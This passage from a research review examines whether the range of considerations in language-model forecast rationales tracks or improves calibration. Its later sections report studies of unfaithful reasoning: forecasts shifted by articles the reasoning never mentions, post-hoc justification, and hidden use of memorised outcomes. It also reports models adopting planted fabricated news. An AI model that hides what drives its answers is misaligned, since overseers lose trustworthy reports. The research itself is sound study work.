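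Once the repeated point is merged, each rationale has seven numbered considerations and a balance score of 0.86 out of 1. Both look broad and fair but omit what mattered most. When the agent tried the Brazilian question again, it found the summit but still gave a forecast of only 35%. In the Nigerian case, its research notes included the union president's remark that members would meet before deciding on further action, but the final rationale left this out. The number of considerations could therefore differ between a reasoning trace and the rationale drawn from it.

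Two failures can't show how often this happens. The experts reviewed only failed forecasts, so they couldn't tell whether the agent's rationales for its successful forecasts were broader, narrower or about the same.

### Prophet Arena's reasoning scores

Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on the prediction market Kalshi, includes more models and a more direct rating of their reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sport. Every model saw the same news summaries and market prices. Most models were better calibrated than the prices, so those models weren't simply repeating the prices.

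For a sample of 100 events, Claude Sonnet 4 read the models' reasoning and scored five things from 1 to 5: the choice of sources, the evidence taken from them, how well the model combined that evidence, whether the probability followed from the reasoning, and how well the model recognised uncertainty and possible counterarguments. The last score is the closest to a measure of breadth. Human raters who scored 170 of the predictions differed from Claude by less than half a point on average.

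Yang and colleagues publish both these scores and calibration for eleven models, but don't correlate the two. The table gives rank correlations calculated from their figures. A positive number means that models with higher reasoning scores tended to make better forecasts. The last two columns leave out the three models with by far the lowest reasoning scores (GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 4).

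| Reasoning score | Accuracy, 11 models | Calibration, 11 models | Accuracy, top 8 | Calibration, top 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | .89 | .43 | .73 | .16 |
| Uncertainty and counterarguments | .80 | .32 | .51 | −.07 |

The scores tracked accuracy well but calibration only weakly. Among the eight stronger models, attention to uncertainty and counterarguments had no visible relationship with calibration. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on this measure, at 3.95, but was among the worst calibrated of the eight. OpenAI's o3 scored a little lower, at 3.87, and was the best calibrated of all the models.

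This is probably the best available comparison between models, but it is fragile. A correlation of .43 among eleven models could be chance, and three of the eleven are the same model, GPT-5, at different settings. The choice of events matters even more. The table's calibration figures come from the full benchmark, while the reasoning scores come from only 100 events. Yang and colleagues also report calibration on those 100 events for five of the models. Across these five, the average reasoning score has a correlation of .90 with calibration on the 100 events and zero with calibration on the full benchmark. Grok 4's calibration error, measured here as an average gap rather than a squared one, was 4 percentage points on the full set and 12 on the smaller one. A hundred events are too few to rank the models reliably, so the weak relationship with calibration may partly result from noisy measurement.

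The stronger models scored similarly on sources, evidence and uncertainty, but differed widely on combining the evidence, where GPT-5 scored 4.14 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.19. Yang and colleagues suggest that once a model can find and extract evidence competently, further gains depend mostly on how well it puts the evidence together. That fits the Brazilian case, where finding the missing consideration moved the forecast by only five points.

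### Forecasts by the same model

All these comparisons are between systems, but someone reading a single model's forecast needs a comparison between that model's own forecasts. Suppose one model usually gives three considerations and its 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time, while another usually gives six and its 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. The model that gives more considerations is better calibrated. But if the first model's 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time whether it gives two considerations or four, counting them doesn't help a reader decide which of its forecasts to trust. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues found that human rationales predicted a forecaster's overall accuracy much better than the accuracy of a single forecast.

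No published study seems to have tested whether breadth of reasoning predicts calibration within one model. The closest studies of single forecasts use a different measure in place of either breadth or calibration.

*ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, comes closest to counting the considerations in a model's reasoning. The number of pieces of evidence, the mix of purposes behind the searches and similar measures were at most weakly related to the Brier score, with no rank correlation above .11 in absolute value. This doesn't rule out a modest effect, because luck keeps any correlation with the scores of single forecasts low. Counting pieces of evidence also differs from counting considerations, since five articles can all make the same point.

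The direction of the evidence mattered much more. When it pointed towards what eventually happened, the four models had Brier scores of 0.12 to 0.14, about the same as the market or slightly better. When it was mixed, they scored 0.27 to 0.30 and the market scored 0.22. Questions with mixed evidence seem to be hard for everyone, and especially for models. A rationale that fairly reports mixed evidence will look balanced, so balance could easily correlate with worse forecasts even if weighing both sides helps.

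In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents had named the right considerations. After each question resolved, another AI system reconstructed which events had mattered most, and the researchers compared the top five with the causes in the agent's forecast. Among agents that searched for evidence and drew a diagram of causes, correct forecasts included 10.8% of these key events and incorrect ones 8.0%. The sources behind correct forecasts were also more relevant, with 62.6% appearing in the reconstruction, compared with 48.0% for incorrect forecasts.

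These results suggest that relevance is a better sign of a correct answer than quantity, but a reader can't measure relevance this way in advance, because the list of key events exists only once the outcome is known. The results also pool six models, so they mix differences between models with differences among each model's own forecasts. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the result for sources was the opposite, although Chi and colleagues caution that the samples for single models are small. "Correct" means the agent chose the right answer, so the comparison doesn't show whether its 80% forecasts came true 80% of the time.

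A single rationale may also be a poor sample of what a model would consider. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models forecast the same events many times and looked for cruxes, factual questions on which the runs disagreed and which could have changed the forecast. For basketball games, they found about 4 distinct cruxes when comparing two runs and 28 when comparing nine, with no sign of levelling off. Some of that variety came from giving the runs different scouting reports. For Metaculus questions, the number settled at about 5. In both cases, someone reading only one run would have missed many of the cruxes that appeared across all of them. A model that gives a narrow rationale in one run could therefore give a much broader one in the next run on the same question.

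Outside forecasting, some evidence links this kind of reasoning to calibration within a model. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that models' stated confidence became more accurate as their reasoning went on. Removing the passages in which a model explored alternatives or went back on an earlier step made its calibration worse. This is encouraging, because exploring alternatives is close to raising contrary considerations. But the questions already had answers, so a model that explored alternatives could often discover that its first answer was wrong. In forecasting, exploration can't reveal an outcome that is still undecided, such as a central bank's next decision.

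How well reasoning traces predict accuracy also depends on the subject. *CoRA* (2026) tested whether surface features of the language in a trace could separate right answers from wrong ones. On medical and general science questions, they often did little better than guessing, with scores near 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did better in mathematics, reaching 0.74 for one model after special training. *TRACE* (2026), which scores the structure of a model's arguments, found that higher scores went with higher accuracy within a model, but that length was an unreliable guide across models and tests. The link between structure and accuracy is based on a model's average scores on whole benchmarks, so it too could reflect the difficulty of the questions.

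## What happens when a model is made to consider more

Question difficulty could explain almost any correlation between a model's reasoning and the quality of its forecasts. Researchers can rule out that explanation with an experiment in which a model answers the same questions under two sets of instructions, only one of which calls for more considerations. Any consistent difference between the forecasts must then come from the instructions.

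However, as with the people Koriat and colleagues studied, instructions to consider more could make all of a model's forecasts better calibrated without making the number of considerations it lists useful to a reader.

### Prompts that ask for breadth

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model forecast the same 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, which resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability. The other 37 added an instruction or changed the wording. The prompts included no search results, so any considerations a model added had to come from its training.

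| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 points |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | −0.004 | 16.2 |
| Multiple reference classes | −0.004 | 13.9 |
| Simulated debate | −0.003 | 13.9 |
| Frequency in similar cases | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | 17.2 |
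| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | +0.033 | 17.5 |

The five prompts from pros and cons to simulated debate come closest to asking the model for a wide range of considerations. All five did slightly better than the control, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The margin of error on each estimate is about ±0.011, so the study could easily have missed a modest but useful benefit.

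It also isn't clear that breadth caused these small gains. Telling the models to reason step by step, with no mention of alternatives, helped about as much. So did asking how often the event would occur in similar cases, which calls for one kind of consideration. The control prompt didn't call for any reasoning, so perhaps any reasoning would have produced the same improvement.

Two prompts made forecasts significantly worse. One told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, and the other, propose-evaluate-select, told it to propose several answers, assess them and pick one. So prompting a model to consider more possibilities can make its forecasts worse.

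Schoenegger and colleagues report accuracy, not calibration, but their figures allow a rough check of calibration. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, their expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the stated probability. If events given probability p happen with a different frequency f, the expected score changes by (p − f)(2p − 1), which is positive when p is too extreme and negative when it is too cautious. A score well above the average of p(1 − p) is therefore a sign of overconfidence.

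The published mean and spread of the forecasts give the average score they would get if calibrated. For the control prompt, that score is 0.21, and the actual score was about 0.22. For pros and cons and for the premortem, both scores are about 0.21. The gap is larger for Bayesian reasoning, where the calibrated score is 0.19 and the actual score was about 0.25, and for propose-evaluate-select, where they are 0.20 and 0.25. With 100 questions, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.02, so only these last two prompts, which made the forecasts worse, show clear overconfidence.

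Asking for objections may have done so little because the models' forecasts were already close to 50%, which left hardly any overconfidence to correct. All five breadth prompts made the forecasts less cautious, moving them further from 50% by between half a point and three points on average. The Bayesian prompt moved them furthest, possibly because the models multiplied the odds for overlapping pieces of evidence, though the study doesn't show that they did.

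### Combining the prompts

In a second experiment, the researchers combined prompts and added two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, which generate a long reasoning trace before they answer. One prompt combined the most promising ideas from research on people by asking for a base rate, pros and cons, a premortem, other scenarios and the frequency in 100 similar cases. It improved the Brier score by 0.009, no more than pros and cons alone did in the first experiment, and again this could be chance. Combining only the scenarios and the premortem made the score 0.004 worse.

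The researchers also adapted a prompt from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early AI forecasting system. That system searched for news and had a model write arguments for both answers before giving a probability. Without the news, the adapted prompt made no clear difference (+0.003).

Only one prompt in the second experiment had a significant effect, and it was harmful (+0.023). Under this prompt, which superforecasters wrote, the model gives its odds, thinks of two or three related statements, gives new odds assuming each statement is true, and then settles on a forecast. It never has to estimate how likely the statements are. Suppose a rate cut has a 40% chance overall but an 80% chance if a large bank fails. The 80% should barely affect the forecast if a bank failure is very unlikely, but a model that has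 just written it down may give it too much weight. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, while the models' overall averages were between 41% and 45%. Unpacking the ways an event could happen raises human probability judgments in roughly the same way.

### Elaborate instructions for newer models

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. Liptay and colleagues compared a simple prompt with an elaborate one that included advice on good forecasting practice, using the BTF-2 questions. Claude Opus 4.6, as an agent that did its own research, had a Brier score of 0.131 with either prompt. Among models that were given research summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score with each prompt, 0.141 with the simple one and 0.129 with the elaborate one. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 0.006 to 0.018).

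Perhaps an agent that searches for its own evidence finds objections and past cases anyway, while a model given a summary has to be prompted to consider them. But the two results come from different models, and the elaborate prompt contained several kinds of advice, so neither result isolates the effect of breadth.

A more structured method isolates it better. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that forecasting agents usually collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then give a probability without showing how the discussion led to it. Their agent first calculates a base probability, using a statistical model if one suits the question. It then looks for factors that the base probability leaves out and multiplies the odds by a number for each one. For the central bank, a base probability of 70% means odds of 2.33 to 1. If fast wage growth halves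 the odds and a committee member's call for a cut multiplies them by 1.5, the result is 1.75 to 1, or 64%.

To avoid double counting, the agent has to merge or discard factors that share a cause. With GPT-5.4, the method had better Brier scores than an ordinary search agent on questions from the prediction markets Polymarket (0.123 versus 0.134) and Kalshi (0.087 versus 0.103).

Adding the factors to the base probability improved accuracy for all three models tested and on every benchmark. This is probably the closest existing test of how adding distinct considerations affects a model's forecast. The benefit was sometimes small, though. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, GPT-5.4 scored 0.098 with the base probability alone and 0.094 with the factors.

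Removing the check for overlapping factors worsened the score from 0.076 to 0.082, which would fit with models counting the same evidence twice when there is no check. But the test covered only 37 events, too few to rule out chance. In a separate review of stock forecasts, a language model judged that 73% of the factors had moved the forecast in the right direction. When it judged the size of a factor's effect to be wrong, the effect was usually too large. An agent that overestimates effects in this way could become more overconfident with each factor it adds, even if the factors don't overlap. However, the reviewing model knew how prices had moved, so hindsight could have biased its judgments.

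### Looking for faults

Evidence from outside forecasting is more encouraging about the effect of contrary considerations, and it includes a direct measure of calibration. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) studied AI agents that write code and then estimate the probability that it works. It compared an ordinary review of the finished code with one in which the agent had to search for bugs and ways the code could fail. With the search, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate fell from 42 to 30 percentage points for a GPT model and from 37 to 24 for a Claude model.

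In ordinary reviews, the agents mostly noted good features of the code and rarely tried to prove it wrong. One reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working. This focus on good features resembles the one-sided recall that makes people overconfident.

The search for faults may have worked partly by making the agents more pessimistic about everything. The GPT model became no better at telling working code from broken code. Given one of each, it would still pick the working code only about 55% of the time. The Claude model improved from 55% to 64%. The agents also took nearly twice as many steps when looking for faults, so some of the benefit may come from extra work. The result may not apply to forecasting, because a bug already exists when the model looks for it and a future event does not.

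What a model is asked to consider affects its calibration, as it does for people. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model, which then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Asking the copy neutrally to think about uncertainty made calibration slightly worse on average, while asking it to find flaws generally improved calibration, especially on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. But only OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 benefited from looking for flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident when it did so, and nearly twice as many of its estimates fell between 90% and 95%.

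### What longer reasoning does to confidence

Another way to make a model consider more is to let it reason for longer. Two studies from 2025 appear to show that this damages calibration, though both results are more complicated.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied how much Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason, from zero to 24,576 tokens. The model read 300 statements from reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, and guessed whether scientists had labelled each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with a little, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The model also overstated the scientists' confidence more as it reasoned more, by 6% with no reasoning and 21.3% with 384 tokens. A similar test on possible causes of cancer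 showed the same pattern.

A model that overstates scientists' confidence isn't necessarily overconfident in its own answers, because it could still give those answers a low probability of being right. Lacombe and colleagues didn't compare that probability with how often the model was right. Their study does give a good reason to prefer evidence to long reflection, since letting Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Some of that gain may come from finding the original reports, which are online.

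Mei and colleagues measured calibration in the ordinary sense, running o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions. On average, more reasoning improved accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and the average calibration gap shrank by 5.5. On SimpleQA, however, accuracy barely rose and the calibration gap grew.

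Their warning that reasoning makes models more overconfident rests partly on questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, where the gap grew by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. So longer reasoning can strengthen a mistaken belief. But someone reading an answer doesn't know whether it is one of the mistakes, and a model can become more confident in its wrong answers and still be better calibrated overall if it is also right more often.

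*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* reached a more favourable conclusion. The researchers compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, sometimes when they were less accurate. To find out why, the researchers removed different parts of one model's reasoning and had it answer again from what remained. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, on two sets of factual questions.

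| Reasoning the model could see | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4.2 | 19.5 |
| Without the discussion of its own confidence | 6.3 | 18.7 |
| Without hedging phrases such as "maybe" | 10.9 | 26.2 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 16.1 | 34.1 |
| None | 15.0 | 35.9 |

When the model's reasoning was cut to only the passages supporting the final answer, it was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning at all. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the worse calibration came from its confidence estimates. Giving three examples of exploratory reasoning to models that don't normally reason at length reduced the average calibration gap on TriviaQA for all three models, in one case from 15.0 points to 2.9.

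The experiment can't fully separate the effect of considering alternatives from the effects of wording and length. Removing "maybe" and similar phrases also hurt calibration, even though it left the considerations in place, and removing the alternatives shortened the reasoning. Still, the experiment is the best evidence that weighing other answers improves a model's calibration and isn't just correlated with it.

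### Length against alternatives

These results conflict partly because the researchers compared different things. The favourable study mostly compared models that reason at length with models that don't, while Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in models that already reason. Both results make sense if some reasoning helps calibration a lot and further reasoning adds little. A test in the favourable study supports this. When the researchers added "Wait," to the end of the models' reasoning to make them continue, calibration didn't reliably improve.

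The type of question probably matters too. A model can often solve a physics problem by working on it longer, but it can't work out an obscure fact that it never learned. In that case, more reasoning mainly produces more text supporting a guess. This would explain why calibration improved on GPQA and worsened on SimpleQA. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because TriviaQA also tests factual knowledge, yet the reasoning models were better calibrated on it with little gain in accuracy. The models also differ, as the gap between o3-mini and Claude shows.

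The content of the extra reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Removing alternatives damaged calibration, and searching for faults improved it in several models, while reasoning for longer did neither reliably. But no one has tested this explanation directly. The researchers who varied reasoning effort didn't count the alternatives at each level, so a model that became more overconfident may have been repeating one argument or adding new ones.

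### Longer reasoning about real events

In forecasting, longer reasoning has mostly helped up to a point. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) had agents forecast 330 events from early 2026 while reading the news day by day, and tested GPT-5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy and a version of the Brier score improved up to the "high" setting, but the highest setting brought no further gain. The agent also searched far more at high effort, so better evidence may explain much of the improvement.

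*QuantSightBench* (2026) is closer to a test of calibration. Models gave a range for each unknown quantity, and the researchers checked how often the true value fell inside it. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share rose from about 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, which is still below the benchmark's lowest confidence level of 80%. GPT-5.1 hardly improved. The models had the same background information at each effort level, so the benefit probably came from the reasoning itself.

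*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a contrary result on 300 questions from Kalshi. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort had an average calibration gap of 39.5 points, the largest of the models tested, while Claude Opus 4.5 had a gap of 12 points and produced one twenty-sixth as much output. The researchers conclude that extra reasoning hurts calibration. But they compared two different models, and GPT-5.2 might have been just as overconfident at low effort.

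More reasoning might harm calibration because a model settles on an answer early and then mostly generates text that agrees with it, which *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) calls hypothesis lock-in. The paper's own experiment gives this explanation little support. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered 47 trick questions, and its calibration gap fell from 10.4 points with light reasoning to 1.5 with heavy reasoning. However, the paper also reports that the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 points at every reasoning level, which is incompatible with gaps that small.

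Recording a model's confidence before and after it reasons would show how much the reasoning changed it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to give both numbers. The first should match the share of attempts at a question that succeed, and the second should reflect whether the current attempt succeeded. On mathematics problems, this roughly halved the calibration gap of the paper's smaller model compared with the best single-number method.

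*FutureSim* provides better evidence of something like lock-in in forecasting. Goel and colleagues started several agents with the weakest agent's forecasts and let them revise these as news arrived over three months. Despite plenty of new evidence and feedback that their forecasts were doing badly, the agents didn't change their probabilities enough. None recovered enough to match the score for making no forecasts at all, although some had scored well above that level when they started from their own forecasts. The agents also sometimes treated explanations they had saved earlier as established fact, which led to overconfident mistakes.

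## Whether the written considerations drive the forecast

A model's written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Changing a model's instructions can change its forecasts, but that doesn't show that the considerations it writes down produce them. The model might arrive at 80% while processing the question and then write reasons that fit.

### Cause and symptom

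If a model's broadly reasoned forecasts are better calibrated than its narrow ones, the breadth may be the cause. For example, writing down the objections to a rate cut might lead the model to lower an overconfident 90% forecast to 80%. But it may also be that when a model has more relevant information, it both forecasts better and has more to write about.

A reader can use the range of considerations as a sign of calibration whether or not those considerations drive the forecast. But a developer who asks a model for more considerations will improve its calibration only if they affect the forecast, and they can't if the model determines the number before writing them.

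A forecast settled that early can still depend on many considerations. A model processes its whole prompt, including any news articles, before it starts writing, so the articles can influence the forecast even if writing about them has no further effect.

### Removing an article

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness directly on forecasts, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained specifically for forecasting. The questions are open-ended, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing on a terror charge, and most prompts include about five news articles. The model writes its reasoning, a short answer and a probability that the answer is correct.

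The researchers took 354 questions and removed one article at a time. If an article had influenced the forecast and the reasoning was faithful, removing it should have changed both the probability and the written reasoning. They compared the average probability from three runs with the article to the average from three runs without it. They also compared the words and character sequences in the reasoning, and counted a change only if the new reasoning differed from the original runs by more than those runs differed from one another.

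Over 1,303 article removals, the change in the model's probability and the change in its reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.215. The probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning did not change. In those 107 cases, the model had apparently relied on the removed article without showing it in its reasoning.

Both measures are noisy, however. A model gives somewhat different probabilities each time it answers the same prompt. If these have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, two averages of three runs will differ by more than five points 35% of the time, even if the articles have no effect. Sarfati and colleagues found the same share (460 of 1,303). The real variation may be smaller, but some of the 460 shifts are probably due to chance. Noise also pulls correlations towards zero, so the true correlation between forecast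 and text is probably stronger than 0.215.

The text measure could overcount or undercount silent cases. It compares wording rather than meaning, so it could miss one deleted consideration in a long trace. But reasoning that ignored the removal would still appear to change about half the time by chance, so the true share of silent cases could be nearly twice 23%. In 78.5% of the silent shifts, the output of a classifier that reads the model's internal activations moved in the same direction as the stated probability, which is some evidence that many of these shifts were real.

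### Adding a false article

Adding evidence gave a much more favourable result. Claude Sonnet wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, then judged whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned it. On 81.2% of the questions, the forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it. On 14.7%, it mentioned the article but did not adopt the false evidence. It adopted the evidence without mentioning the article on only 12 questions (2.5%).

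This is consistent with the removal test. A mention is easier to detect than a change in wording, and an invented article written to mislead probably stands out more than one of five ordinary ones. The model may write down whatever moves its forecast most and leave out several smaller influences.

Newer and larger models are just as open about relying on planted evidence. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, put an invented news report among the passages that models read before forecasting share prices. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash cited the invented event as the reason for the forecast in 95% of their rationales and questioned it in only 6%. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a forecaster that raised its estimate of the chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent from 15% to 95% after reading five fabricated articles.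 Its reasoning cited them as "recent confirmed developments" and explicitly discounted the base rate.

But a model can write down a consideration that has no visible effect on its forecast. Zhang and Stadie gave the same three models two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions. Of the 614 rationales, 83% mentioned the conflict, yet none hedged on whether the price would rise or fall. The models were equally likely to give a decisive number whether or not they had mentioned the conflict. The median predicted move was 1.9 times as large as without the invented articles.

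This result is probably the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis, because a coder would count the conflicting evidence as two considerations and score the rationale as balanced. However, the models predicted the size of price moves, so the experiment doesn't measure probability calibration.

In systems with several agents, the rationale and the forecast can come from different parts of the system. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt one system in which a supervising model reviews ten agents' forecasts. In 29% of runs, the supervisor's output included a note that the invented event had thin sourcing. But the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. In nearly all the others, such a note could not affect the result.

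### Answering without writing reasons

Sarfati and colleagues also tested the forecaster without written reasoning. They gave a 32-billion-parameter version an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer immediately, and compared these answers with its ordinary ones. The model answered each question ten times in each condition.

| Question set | Rank correlation between confidence with and without reasoning | Same answer with and without reasoning |
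|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 0.78 | 56% |

Reasoning didn't systematically raise or lower confidence. It improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main test set and by less on the other two. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and produced the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

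The answer still differed on a third of the main questions, but the model's answers also vary between ordinary runs, so reasoning needn't have caused all of those differences. The confidence result matters more here, because if the model states nearly the same confidence without writing any considerations, they can't be the main reason its confidence varies between questions. In this model, breadth is probably at most a symptom of good calibration. However, the researchers averaged confidence over ten runs, so broader reasoning could still shift it in individual runs in ways that cancel out.

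In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence that Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model, forms its confidence along with its answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked. When they copied the stored activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The main experiments suppressed written reasoning, so they show that a model can form a confidence level without it, but they don't show whether reasoning would have made a difference.

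Other models do seem to depend on what they write. In the trivia experiment in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, removing the alternatives from a model's reasoning made its confidence much less accurate. The forecaster may differ because its developers rewarded it for forecasting, which could have taught it to judge its confidence directly from the question and articles. But the trivia experiment relied on edited text, and Macar (2025) warns in *Thought Branches* that artificial edits to reasoning can have small and unstable effects. Macar considers it more reliable to have the model rewrite everything after a given point many times and compare the results.

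Reasoning also helps some kinds of prediction more than others. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 was about five points more accurate when it was allowed to reason before answering. GPT-5 also improved with a larger thinking budget, but each increase helped less. Llama 3.1, which the researchers only told to reason first, became slightly less accurate. The forced-answer result is therefore strong evidence about one small forecasting model on open-ended questions, but much weaker evidence about large general-purpose models on yes-or-no questions.

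### Larger models and hidden influences

A larger model's written reasoning isn't necessarily more faithful. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. They interrupted the reasoning at various points and made the model answer, and they had another model guess the answer from the text written so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the interrupted model often gave its final answer long before the other model could guess it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1's final answer emerged at about the same rate in both tests, so the written steps seemed to help produce it.

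On the same MMLU questions, larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 tended to settle on an answer earlier than the smallest one, presumably because they knew more of the answers. Forecasting is not clearly a recall task or a reasoning task, because a model can neither recall a future event nor fully work it out.

When a model settles on an answer early, it can choose its reasons to fit that answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could usually predict five small models' answers from their internal activations before any reasoning began. Pushing those activations towards the opposite answer often changed both the answer and the reasons. In one case, the model justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. The early activations were less predictive for logical deduction, where most of the models needed the reasoning.

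An early answer isn't always final. Models rarely needed their reasoning to answer questions about anachronisms, but replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of their answers. Predictions from activations can also mislead. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) found that just before one model named a wrong candidate, a classifier could identify that candidate 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. A classifier that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting the next word. The pattern reversed with a different model, task and method. This objection doesn't apply to the forced-answer test, which uses the model's actual output, but an answer given under interruption doesn't prove that the model had firmly committed to it either.

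The clearest evidence of a hidden influence on large models' forecasts comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They asked nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to forecast events as if it were January 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. The models trained to reason at length kept later information out of 98.8% of their traces, yet all nine still forecast these events better than events that were new to them.

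The older events might have been easier, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, had 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on events new to both. Memory of the outcomes had apparently improved DeepSeek's forecasts without appearing in its reasoning, so a count of the written considerations would miss the most important one. A model can't remember the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet, but other impressions from training could also affect its forecast without appearing in its reasoning.

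Writing out the reasoning doesn't necessarily correct such influences. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B gave sources with impossible statistics nearly as much credit as sources with valid ones, whether or not the models reasoned first.

### How people justify their forecasts

Human forecasters can also settle on a number first. Someone may have a hunch that a rate cut has an 80% chance and then look for reasons to support it, which confirmation bias makes easy to find.

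He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested models for a similar habit. A forecaster who expects further thought to raise an 80% forecast to 85% should say 85% straight away. So if a forecaster updates rationally, the starting belief shouldn't predict the direction of later changes. The researchers fitted this line:

change in belief = constant + M × starting belief

M should be zero. If it is 0.1, a forecast that starts at 80% will on average rise five points more (or fall five points less) than one that starts at 30%. He et al. found positive values across many models, including on forecasting questions, and higher values were associated with worse Brier scores. These results are consistent with models choosing reasons to suit their initial view.

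The researchers had another model estimate the beliefs from the text. Random errors in its estimates of the starting belief would make M look smaller, so the real tendency may be stronger. A positive M isn't always harmful, since a model that starts out too cautious should become more confident. But the link between M and worse accuracy suggests that the models weren't usually correcting excessive caution.

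Reasons written after a choice can still affect later judgments, at least in people. Volunteers in a study by Koriat and colleagues chose an answer and then wrote down a reason against it, which improved the calibration of the probabilities they gave next. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that giving people and models arguments written by language models changed how plausible they judged an answer to be. It is unclear whether the reasons a model writes under ordinary instructions affect its own forecast in the same way.

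### What an unfaithful text can still reveal

The breadth of a rationale could help a reader judge a forecast even if it had no effect on the forecast itself. Suppose a model settles every forecast before it writes anything. It has good information on half of its questions. When it forecasts 80%, the event happens 80% of the time on those questions and 65% of the time on the rest. It writes broad rationales for 70% of the questions it has good information on and 30% of the others.

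| | Broad rationales | Narrow rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions the model is well informed about | 70% | 30% |
| Share of 80% forecasts that come true | 75.5% | 69.5% |

A reader would be right to trust the broad rationales more. But if a new prompt requires five considerations every time, every rationale will be broad, and breadth will no longer distinguish better forecasts from worse ones. The forecasts will be exactly as good as before, with 72.5% of the events happening.

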